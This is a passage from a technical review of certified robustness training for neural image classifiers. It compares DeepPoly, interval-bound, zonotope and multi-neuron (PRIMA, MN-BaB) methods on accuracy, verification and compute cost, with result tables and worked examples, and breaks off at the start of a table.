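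| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | DeepPoly with RGS | 72.64 | 61.23 | 59.34 |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 63.24 |

DeepPoly with RGS had the highest natural and certified accuracy on both CNN5 and CNN5-L. A better verifier would not have changed the order on CNN5-L, because the attack left 59.05% of the images correct on the MTL-IBP network, less than the 59.34% that MN-BaB certified on the DeepPoly network. DeepPoly with RGS also did best on CNN5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with a certified accuracy of 19.73% compared with 18.07% for MTL-IBP.

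Smoothing explains only a small part of DeepPoly's lead over plain IBP on CIFAR-10. DeepPoly with ordinary gradients was almost eight points ahead of IBP on CNN5, and RGS added less than two. The paradox of certified training therefore did not appear in this setting. On MNIST with changes of 0.1, most of the lead came from smoothing. Without it, DeepPoly and IBP training were about equal on CNN5, at 95.95% and 95.82%, and RGS raised DeepPoly to 97.15%.

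For larger perturbations, intervals still work better. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached a certified accuracy of 25.25% on CNN5, compared with 29.12% for IBP and 29.62% for MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations make many more neurons unstable, and that DeepPoly does not restrict the network enough to keep it verifiable. But the DeepPoly network classified only 25.93% of the images correctly under attack, fewer than the verifier certified on the IBP network, so the DeepPoly network was less robust, not just harder to verify.

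Combining the methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained weights and continued training with DeepPoly and RGS, which raised certified accuracy from 29.12% to 29.25% and natural accuracy from 41.05% to 41.66%. On MNIST with changes of 0.3, the same procedure raised certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69%, about the same as MTL-IBP's 88.68%.

### What DeepPoly training costs

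Balauca and colleagues report GPU time per epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Multiplying by the number of epochs gives these approximate totals:

| Network and data | Training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny, MNIST | DeepPoly with PGPE | 260 |
| CNN3-tiny, MNIST | α-CROWN with PGPE | 880 |
| CNN3, MNIST | DeepPoly with PGPE | 540 |
| CNN5, MNIST | IBP | 0.17 |
| CNN5, MNIST | MTL-IBP | 0.67 |
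| CNN5, MNIST | DeepPoly with RGS | 70 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 | IBP | 1 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 | MTL-IBP | 3.2 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 | DeepPoly with RGS | 350 |
| CNN5-L, CIFAR-10 | DeepPoly with RGS | 700 |

The last row refers to Nvidia's A100, a faster GPU than the L4 used for the others.

On MNIST, training with DeepPoly and RGS took one GPU-hour per epoch for 70 epochs, 420 times as long as IBP, which finished in ten minutes. RGS accounts for about a factor of two, so DeepPoly alone would take roughly 35 GPU-hours, or 210 times as long as IBP. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from the bound rather than the smoothing.

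PGPE is far slower. Balauca and colleagues estimate that it takes 40 GPU-hours per epoch on the MNIST version of CNN5. At that rate, the 150 epochs they used on smaller networks would take 6,000 GPU-hours. Using more samples per step also helps little. In a test on CNN3, increasing the samples from 64 to 1,024 raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points but increased GPU time from 88 to 1,192 hours.

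A developer who can choose the network's size will usually get better results by training a larger network with intervals. CNN7 is too large for DeepPoly training in practice, but with MTL-IBP it reaches 63.24%, almost four points above the best CNN5-L. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which also uses intervals, has since reached 64.43% with this type of network, with a natural accuracy of 81.59%.

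Training with tight bounds makes better use of a small network. CNN5-L trained with DeepPoly and RGS beat CNN7 trained with plain IBP on both natural and certified accuracy, with about a fourteenth of the weights. This could matter for aircraft controllers and medical devices, which Balauca and colleagues mention because these systems often use even smaller networks.

Comparisons like these also depend on how carefully researchers tuned each method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for good settings of the interval-based methods. They found that many published results came from poorly chosen settings, and that the progress of recent years shrank once every method was properly tuned. They also object to comparing single results, because most methods can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy,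 and instead compare the whole range of combinations that each method can reach.

On CNN5-L, DeepPoly with RGS was ahead on both measures, and Balauca and colleagues had tuned the competing methods extensively, so its lead is not just such a trade. Better settings might still narrow or widen the lead, but a thorough search for DeepPoly is hardly practical. An earlier benchmark of interval-based methods tried up to 250 settings. Trying that many with DeepPoly for CNN5 on CIFAR-10, at 350 GPU-hours each, would take almost 90,000 GPU-hours.

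### Training on the size of the output set

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) keeps ordinary gradient descent but changes what the loss measures. The method encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and vectors called generators. Each generator can shift a point forwards or backwards by up to its full length, independently of the others. Linear layers transform the centre and the generators exactly. The method replaces each unstable ReLU with a linear function plus a new generator that covers the error.

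For the two-neuron network, with the weight a and inputs between −1 and 1, this gives

y = a + a·x₁ + (a/2)·e₁ + (a/2)·e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ stand for the errors at the two ReLUs and vary independently between −1 and 1. The centre is a, and the generators are a, a/2 and a/2. The terms in x₂ cancel, as they do in CROWN, and y lies between −a and 3a.

The loss combines accuracy at the centre with the size of the set:

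(1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at the centre) + (τ/ε) · (size).

Here ε is the permitted perturbation and τ balances the two terms. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. In the example it is a·√1.5, or about 1.22a. IBP's loss depends only on the worst corner of the output box, whereas the size term pulls every point of the set towards the centre. Koller and colleagues call the result a gradient set because each point has its own gradient. The weights still receive one combined update.

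The size term doesn't depend on the property to be proved. In the example, it keeps pushing *a* down even when 3*a* is far below the limit of 2.5. A low loss therefore doesn't prove the property, and a verifier has to check each test image afterwards. Koller and colleagues used a single zonotope calculation per image, without branch and bound, which took about 30 minutes for 10,000 MNIST images. The table shows percentages for a six-layer network, averaged over the best three of five runs.

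| Data and perturbation | Training | Natural accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 97.76 | 96.32 | 95.58 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Set-based | 98.76 | 97.52 | 95.89 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | IBP | 72.33 | 61.27 | 46.93 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Set-based | 82.66 | 72.35 | 39.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 46.54 | 42.13 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Set-based | 63.87 | 55.17 | 37.79 |
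| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 9.62 | 8.76 | 2.89 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Set-based | 16.70 | 14.80 | 0.02 |

Set-based training improved natural accuracy and resistance to attack on all four data sets, but it did not consistently produce more proofs, and on Tiny ImageNet it produced almost none. A complete verifier might prove more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 17 points higher than certified accuracy, but Koller and colleagues wanted networks that a fast check could verify.

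The IBP results on CIFAR-10 also look weak. Balauca and colleagues reached 45.36% certified accuracy with a smaller IBP-trained network, which is higher than even the 42.13% accuracy under attack reported here. Kaulen and colleagues describe this kind of problem. The weak baseline makes set-based training look better than it should.

The size term makes networks easier to verify. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased certified accuracy from 31.98% to 41.57%, while natural accuracy fell from 61.42% to 54.90%. Both accuracies were lower at τ = 0.3 than at 0.1. Tighter enclosures also helped in a separate test on MNIST, where set-based training certified 97.08% of the images with zonotopes and 95.96% with intervals. The new loss may not explain the zonotopes' advantage, since Jovanović and colleagues had already found a case where zonotopes beat intervals for input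 changes of 0.1.

Set-based training took 61 seconds per epoch on MNIST, compared with 20 for IBP and 6 for ordinary training. Two shortcuts partly explain why it is much closer to IBP's speed than DeepPoly training is. Koller and colleagues carry the ReLU errors through the later layers as intervals instead of separate generators, and they build a smaller input set from a few attack directions instead of using one generator for each pixel. This smaller set does not contain every permitted image, so the enclosure computed in training does not bound the whole region, though the final check does cover it.

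A follow-up by the same group, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, uses zonotopes in a loss that does prove the property when it reaches zero. The network is a barrier certificate, a function B of a system's state that shows the system can never become unsafe. B must be positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it is zero. B would have to rise through zero on any path from a starting state to an unsafe one, which the last condition rules out.

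The loss is the sum of the largest possible violations of the three conditions, computed with zonotopes. The states where B is zero change whenever the weights do, so at every step the method encloses them again by splitting the state space and discarding the pieces where B cannot be zero. On 13 test systems with two to nine dimensions, all ten runs per system produced a proof, in 0.5 to 19 seconds on average.

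FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and searching for counterexamples, failed in some runs on three of the systems. It took 48 seconds on an eight-dimensional system where the zonotope method took one, but it was faster on four others. The zonotope method succeeded in every run, but this depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. In further tests on three of the systems, its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the network and on how finely the method divided the state space.

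## PRIMA and joint bounds on several neurons, in training and in final checks

No published work appears to have trained a network with PRIMA in the loop. Mao, Zhang and Vechev write in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) that certified training has so far relied on bounds that treat each neuron separately, and they leave training with joint bounds to future work. A 2026 version of the paper still includes this statement.

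The main obstacle is time, because training would repeat PRIMA's hull computations and linear programs for every image in every pass through the data. Müller and colleagues measured 159 seconds per image on a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons. At that speed, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 110 days. On their fastest network, PRIMA took 11 seconds per image, so a pass would still take more than seven days. DeepPoly training with smoothing took about an hour per pass on CNN5. PRIMA's times include some extra exact calculations that training could omit, but the gap is very large.

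The discrete choices in the hull computation also make the bound hard to differentiate. Gradient-free training with PGPE would avoid this problem, and Balauca and colleagues suggest it for small networks. But they computed 256 losses per update, so at 11 seconds per bound a single pass through MNIST would take more than five years on one machine. Their experiment with α-CROWN is the closest anyone has come to training with joint bounds, but α-CROWN still bounds neurons one at a time.

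### PRIMA as a final check

Developers have so far used joint bounds only on finished networks. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method behind the verifier kPoly, which bounds k ReLUs of a layer together. kPoly computes exact hulls, which limits how many groups it can handle. PRIMA's approximate hulls are about 200 times faster to compute, so it can process up to a hundred times as many groups. A third verifier, OptC2V, instead links the output of one ReLU to all the neurons that feed into it.

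Müller and colleagues compared these verifiers on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows how many images each verifier proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column gives an upper limit on how many any verifier could prove robust. A network named 5×100 has five hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | Trained on | Perturbation | kPoly | OptC2V | β-CROWN | PRIMA | Limit |
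|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | ordinary images | 0.026 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | – | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 8×100 | ordinary images | 0.026 | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | – | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 5×200 | ordinary images | 0.015 | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | – | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 8×200 | ordinary images | 0.015 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | – | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
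| MNIST ConvBig | a verifier's bound | 0.3 | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 773 (144 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | attacked images | 2/255 | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 462 (26 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | attacked images | 2/255 | 459 (346 s) | – | 493 (164 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | a verifier's bound | 8/255 | 245 (91 s) | – | 249 (31 s) | 249 (64 s) | 290 |

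PRIMA verified more images than kPoly and OptC2V on every network, and the gains were largest after ordinary training. On the 5×100 network, DeepPoly alone verified about 16% of the images, while PRIMA verified 51%. On eight networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, PRIMA verified between 14 and 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. It took from 28 seconds to more than five minutes per image on these networks, while DeepPoly took a second or less.

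The comparison with β-CROWN is closer. β-CROWN verified slightly more images on both networks trained on attacked images. In a separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, PRIMA verified 57 and β-CROWN 43 on one network, while PRIMA verified 43 and β-CROWN 46 on another. β-CROWN runs entirely on a graphics processor, while PRIMA solves its linear programs on a CPU.

Müller and colleagues also applied PRIMA to a network of 107,000 neurons that steers a car from camera images. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, it narrowed the certified range of steering angles from 19.6 to 16.5 degrees.

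How much PRIMA adds depends on how the network was trained. On the two networks trained on attacked images, PRIMA verified 47 and 24 more images than kPoly. (The paper's text gives the gains over kPoly and OptC2V as 34 to 63, which does not match its table.) On the ResNet, which was trained on a verifier's bound, PRIMA verified only four more.

Part of this contrast arises because PRIMA had less room to improve on kPoly on the ResNet, where kPoly left at most 45 images still to prove, against 83 and 154 on the other two networks. PRIMA proved 9% of those 45 images, compared with 57% and 16% on the other two. The MNIST ConvBig network doesn't fit the pattern neatly. It too had been trained on a verifier's bound, yet PRIMA proved 39 more images than kPoly, although OptC2V and β-CROWN did almost as well as PRIMA. The networks also differ in size and data, so they are weak evidence about the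 effect of training.

### Joint constraints inside branch and bound

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) provides a better comparison. Its verifier, MN-BaB, uses PRIMA's inequalities inside branch and bound without solving linear programs. It adds each inequality to the bound with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does with the conditions of a branch.

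In the two-neuron example, PRIMA's inequality is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

The right side minus the left side is never negative, so adding γ times this difference to y gives a valid upper bound for any γ ≥ 0:

y ≤ a(h₁ + h₂) + γ(1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2 − h₁ − h₂).

Substituting backwards with CROWN's lines turns this into a bound of 3a − γ for γ ≤ a. The bound equals CROWN's 3a when γ = 0 and falls to the true maximum, 2a, when γ = a, where the terms in h₁ and h₂ cancel. Gradient descent can find this value of γ on a graphics processor.

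The technique also removes one obstacle to training, because for a fixed set of inequalities the bound is computed with matrix operations that have gradients. The hulls would still have to be recomputed as the weights change during training.

MN-BaB also has its own rule for choosing which neuron to split. The rule gives priority to neurons whose joint inequalities affect the bound most, and it divides the expected improvement by the computation the split requires.

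Ferrari and colleagues tested MN-BaB on ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Both were trained on attacked images, with changes of up to 4/255 for A and 8/255 for B. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images each method could prove robust to changes of 1/255, and its average time per image.

| Method | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron bounds, no splitting | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
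| Joint bounds, no splitting | 39 (13.2 s) | 61 (4.1 s) |
| Single-neuron bounds, standard splitting | 42 (247.1 s) | 61 (78.3 s) |
| Joint bounds, standard splitting | 47 (212.8 s) | 63 (65.5 s) |
| Joint bounds, MN-BaB's own splitting rule | 55 (170.7 s) | 67 (37.8 s) |
| Upper limit for any verifier | 75 | 71 |
| Correctly classified without perturbation | 84 | 79 |

Joint bounds helped more on A than on B, both with and without splitting. The most relevant result for training is in the first row, where the simplest check proved 58 images on B in less than a second per image. That is more than the full MN-BaB proved on A in almost three minutes per image. Stronger training made the slow verifier largely unnecessary, but it lowered natural accuracy by five points. A perfect verifier might still prove more images on A, because attacks failed on 75 images there and only 71 on B.

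Training on a verifier's bound can leave no room for a better verifier to raise certified accuracy. In Balauca and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, certified accuracy already equalled accuracy under attack, which is its upper limit.

Joint bounds reduced the number of pieces that branch and bound had to examine by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The average time on ResNet6-A fell only from 247 to 213 seconds, partly because each joint bound takes longer to compute. On a larger network, ResNet8-A, MN-BaB verified 23 images, β-CROWN 18, and PRIMA combined with a partial exact encoding 11. At most 70 images could have been verified, so most of them remained undecided.

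A verifier can save time by computing joint bounds for only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) chooses these neurons with rules designed for branch and bound, which already identify neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose. Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. Marabou then solved 49% more robustness questions in 17% less time. Computing fewer joint bounds would help in training too, but Shmuel and Katz did not train networks.

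### What single-neuron bounds cannot do with any weights

Training can adapt a network to a loose bound, but only if suitable weights exist. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied when such weights exist. They call a method precise for a network if its bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the network's output on every box of inputs. Every ReLU network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function, and they asked which of these functions have at least one ReLU network for which a given method is precise.

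With a single input, the answer depends on the method:

- Interval bounds can be precise for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|.
- DeepPoly can also be precise for every convex function. So can the triangle relaxation, the tightest enclosure of a single ReLU, which uses the upper line and both lower lines at once.
- Joint bounds on all ReLUs of a layer can be precise for every function, and a network with one hidden layer is enough.

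With two inputs, single-neuron bounds fail even on the larger of two numbers. A network can compute it as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU's linear upper bound is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum avoids the problem. Such a network has only finitely many linear pieces, so some small box on the line x = y must exist in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. There, they can replace the whole network with a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds. Since the network computes the maximum, the replacement must be the formula above, whose bound is too high by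 half the width of the box.

A joint bound can be exact here. If h is the output of the ReLU, then h is at most 1 − y because x is at most 1, so y + h is at most 1. Mao and colleagues obtain this inequality by bounding h together with both values that enter the layer, x − y and y. PRIMA would not find this inequality, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one. Its bound would be 1.5, the same as with the triangle relaxation.

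Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest possible joint bound on every layer can be wrong by any amount on some networks. In their example, a first layer with two neurons can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Every convex enclosure of the outputs also contains (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the two outputs u₁ and u₂. This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce, so the computed minimum is too low. Bounding several layers together does not solve the problem in general, even when it covers 99% of the layers at a time.

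A complete verifier therefore has to split the problem. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more pieces with the tightest layer-by-layer joint bounds than with single-neuron bounds, and that in one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. This agrees with the reduction that Ferrari and colleagues measured, but the theorem is about the number of pieces, not the running time. It also assumes that the verifier keeps splitting until its bounds are certain to be exact, while real verifiers stop as soon as a bound proves the property.

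### The best network each verifier could certify

Mao and colleagues also show that, for any network and any single convex input region, another network computes the same function on that region and has exact joint bounds. They construct it by adding layers that clip the output to its true range. The construction is not practical, because it requires knowing the output's minimum and maximum, which the verifier was supposed to find.

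They present this as an advantage over single-neuron bounds, but the two theorems set different tests. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box, while clipping has to work on only one region. On one region, clipping makes even interval bounds exact. The network

1 − ReLU(1 − max(x, y))

still computes the maximum when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Intervals place max(x, y) between 0 and 2, so 1 − max(x, y) lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output between 0 and 1, and the final output between 0 and 1, which is its true range. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the intervals still allow an output of 1, which is twice the true maximum.

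So if a function obeys a rule on a single region, interval bounds can prove it when the developer is free to choose the network that represents the function. An image classifier is harder, because the same weights have to work for the regions around many images. But a proof of robustness doesn't require exact bounds if the correct class wins by a clear margin. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that covers this case: for any continuous function and any permitted error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error on every box. That network may be far too large to use.

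The choice of verifier matters more when the size of the network is fixed, as in the two-neuron example, where the joint bound allowed twice the weight that IBP did. PRIMA's constraints include the ones around single neurons, so the best network it can verify must be at least as good as the best one DeepPoly can verify.

Tighter bounds can also increase the number of exactly bounded networks that training could find. For a convex function of one input with ten bends, Baader and colleagues' standard construction gives 1,024 networks that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly, since each of the ten ReLUs can be active on either side of its bend. If DeepPoly always uses lower lines of slope 0, only one network of a similar form has exact bounds.

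No one has measured how much accuracy joint bounds would add to a realistic network. Jumps or local minima in the loss could cancel their advantage, as they did for DeepPoly before smoothing.

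## Image classifiers trained on partial bounds and checked by a complete verifier

Most of the ReLU image classifiers with the highest certified accuracy were trained with losses that are not valid bounds, so a complete verifier has to prove their robustness after training. SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP train this way, combining interval bounds with attacks, which search for harmful changes to an image.

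For an image of class c, classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss

L = log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_c)),

where s_c is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the scores sᵢ of the wrong classes. Robust training tries to lower the worst value of L over all permitted changes to the image. A common attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random permitted image and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The attack may miss the worst image, so its loss can be too low. The IBP loss puts interval bounds in place of the differences sᵢ − s_c, so it can be too high.

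Neither attacks nor IBP works well alone as a training method. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained the seven-layer network CNN7 on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255. With attacks alone, the network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but the verifier MN-BaB could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images in 1,000 seconds each. With IBP, certified accuracy was 55.99%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 67.49%.

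### Four losses between an attack and a bound

SABR applies IBP to a small box near an attack. If the permitted change is ε, the attack first finds a harmful image x′. SABR then places a box of radius λε around x′, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves it inwards if it sticks out of the permitted region. The loss is

L_SABR = the IBP loss over the small box.

In the two-neuron network y = a(h₁ + h₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2a and the interval bound is 4a. If the attack finds the input (1, 0), where y is at its maximum, and λ is 0.1, the small box covers x₁ from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. Both neurons then lie between 0.7 and 1.1, and the bound on y is 2.2a. For the safe weight a = 1.2, this bound is 2.64, only slightly above the limit of 2.5, while the IBP bound is 4.8.

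TAPS divides the network instead of the input region. Intervals bound the values that leave the first part of the network, and an attack searches that box for the values that do most harm in the second part. If mᵢ is the largest difference sᵢ − s_c that the attack finds for wrong class i, the loss is

L_TAPS = log(1 + Σ exp(mᵢ)).

The intervals overestimate the range and the attack underestimates the worst case, so the two errors partly cancel. They do not cancel in the two-neuron network, because the looseness arises in the first layer. That layer's box includes the point z₁ = z₂ = 2, which no input can produce, and an attack on the rest of the network finds 4a there, the same value IBP gives. STAPS uses the same loss but starts from SABR's small box.

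MTL-IBP computes both losses over the full region and takes a weighted average:

L_MTL = (1 − τ) · L_attack + τ · L_IBP.

At τ = 0 this is training on attacks, and at τ = 1 it is IBP training. SABR's λ works similarly. At λ = 0 the box contains only the attacked image, and at λ = 1 it covers the full region.

### Why a low loss no longer proves robustness

With plain IBP, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) on an image proves that no permitted change to the image can alter the network's answer. When the loss is that low, the sum of exponentials is less than 1, so each exponential is less than 1 and the upper bound on every sᵢ − s_c is negative.

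SABR loses this guarantee because its box leaves out most of the region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a box with a tenth of the region's width in every direction has 10⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume. The bound still covers the whole region if the attack has found the worst image, because the small box contains that image. But the attack can fail. Suppose it starts at (−0.5, 0) in the two-neuron network. Both neurons are inactive there, so the gradient is zero and the attack does not move. The small box gives y = 0 for every weight a, so SABR does not penalise a = 2, although y can then reach 4. A quarter of all starting points lie in this flat area. Restarting the attack makes failure less likely but cannot rule it out.

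For changes of 2/255, SABR and STAPS also multiply the bounds of each ReLU by 0.8. In the example where the attack succeeded, this lowers the bound on y from 2.2a to 1.76a, below the true maximum. TAPS can miss violations too, because it uses an attack instead of bounds in the later layers.

MTL-IBP still contains a valid bound, but with little weight. Since neither term is negative, L_IBP is at most L_MTL/τ. Mao and colleagues got their best result at 2/255 with τ = 0.01, so L_MTL would have to fall below 0.007 before it proved anything. Training seldom gets that far. They checked each of their networks for 2/255 with three verifiers of increasing strength, and these are the percentages of test images that each could certify:

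| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Interval bounds certify almost no images on the MTL-IBP network, but MN-BaB certifies more images on it than on any other network. Because MN-BaB checks the finished weights, a bad training signal can reduce the number of proofs but cannot make a proof false.

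Branch and bound succeeds on these networks because they have few unstable neurons to split. When Mao and colleagues sampled inputs around the test images, 1.53% of the neurons in the MTL-IBP network switched between active and inactive, and interval bounds gave an upper limit of 3.42%. For the IBP network, the figures were 0.97% and 1.26%. Even so, the MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours to train and 75 to verify, and the IBP network took 3 and 36.

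### The same methods under equal conditions

Before CTBench, researchers usually compared a new method with older published results, which had been obtained with different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues put all the methods into one library and trained CNN7 with each, tuning the settings. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of images. The table gives natural and certified accuracy in percent.

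| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

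MTL-IBP reaches 64.41% at 2/255, up from 63.24% in its original publication and five points above the best DeepPoly network with smoothing.

For small perturbations, most of the claimed progress remained. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 10.4 points, compared with 8.4 here. On TinyImageNet, the lead fell from 8.2 points to 7.9.

At 8/255, the published lead was only 0.47 points, and it shrank to 0.13. In three repeated runs, MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% verified accuracy and IBP 34.99%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.04% in 2018 with plain intervals. MTL-IBP's real advantage is in natural accuracy, where it leads IBP by almost six points.

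The best settings help explain this. At 2/255, SABR worked best with λ = 0.1 and MTL-IBP with τ = 0.01, so both relied mainly on attacks. At 8/255, the best values were λ = 0.7 and τ = 0.5, which bring both methods much closer to plain IBP. With less weight on intervals, the verifier would presumably face too many unstable neurons to finish.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, none of the six networks had a certificate for 5,206 of the 10,000 test images. Mao and colleagues calculate that this number would be about 766 if the failures were independent. They suggest that some images are inherently harder to certify, and that training might improve if it began with the easier ones.

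### Comparing whole trade-off curves

CTBench tuned each method mainly for certified accuracy. To compare whole trade-off curves between natural and certified accuracy, Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, using an optimiser that maximised both. They guided the search with fast bounds, then checked the most promising networks with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

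The table gives the natural and certified accuracy of one network from each curve. For SABR, this network is the listed one with the highest natural accuracy, and for the others it is the one with the highest certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
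| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

For the smaller perturbations, SABR gives the highest natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. The choice between them matters most on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is three percentage points higher and SABR's natural accuracy is over two points higher.

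At 8/255, all four methods supplied part of the combined curve. Kaulen and colleagues found IBP and CROWN-IBP stronger where natural accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP stronger where certified accuracy is high. The networks they list don't clearly show this order, since IBP has the highest certified accuracy among them and SABR the highest natural accuracy. Many of the differences are also not much larger than the half point that Kaulen and colleagues treat as insignificant, so no method seems to have a clear lead.

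CROWN-IBP improved the most at 2/255. Its natural accuracy rose by almost nine points over CTBench's result and its certified accuracy by almost four, which halved its gap to MTL-IBP in certified accuracy to 3.6 points. Part of the gain may come from computing a separate bound for each wrong class, which CTBench had skipped to save time. CROWN-IBP trains on a valid bound, so the advantage of partial bounds over valid ones is smaller than it appeared in earlier comparisons.

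These percentages are probably somewhat too high as forecasts for new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. This doesn't invalidate any proof, but it favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every curve for 2/255 was lower. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, because they took the separate images from the training set.

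### Learning from a robust teacher

Networks trained only on attacks are accurate and hard to fool but almost impossible to verify. Two papers from 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a certifiable student network with the same architecture.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. It starts from CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that averages the score differences from the attack and from IBP before computing the loss. CC-Dist adds the penalty

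β · Σ max((lⱼ − tⱼ)², (uⱼ − tⱼ)²),

where tⱼ is the teacher's j-th feature on the unaltered image. The numbers lⱼ and uⱼ are the ends of an interval for the student's feature, which CC-Dist obtains by shrinking the IBP interval towards the feature's value on the attacked image. The penalty is small only if the whole interval lies close to the teacher's value. These are averages over six runs:

| Data and perturbation | CC-IBP, natural / certified | CC-Dist, natural / certified |
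|---|---|---|
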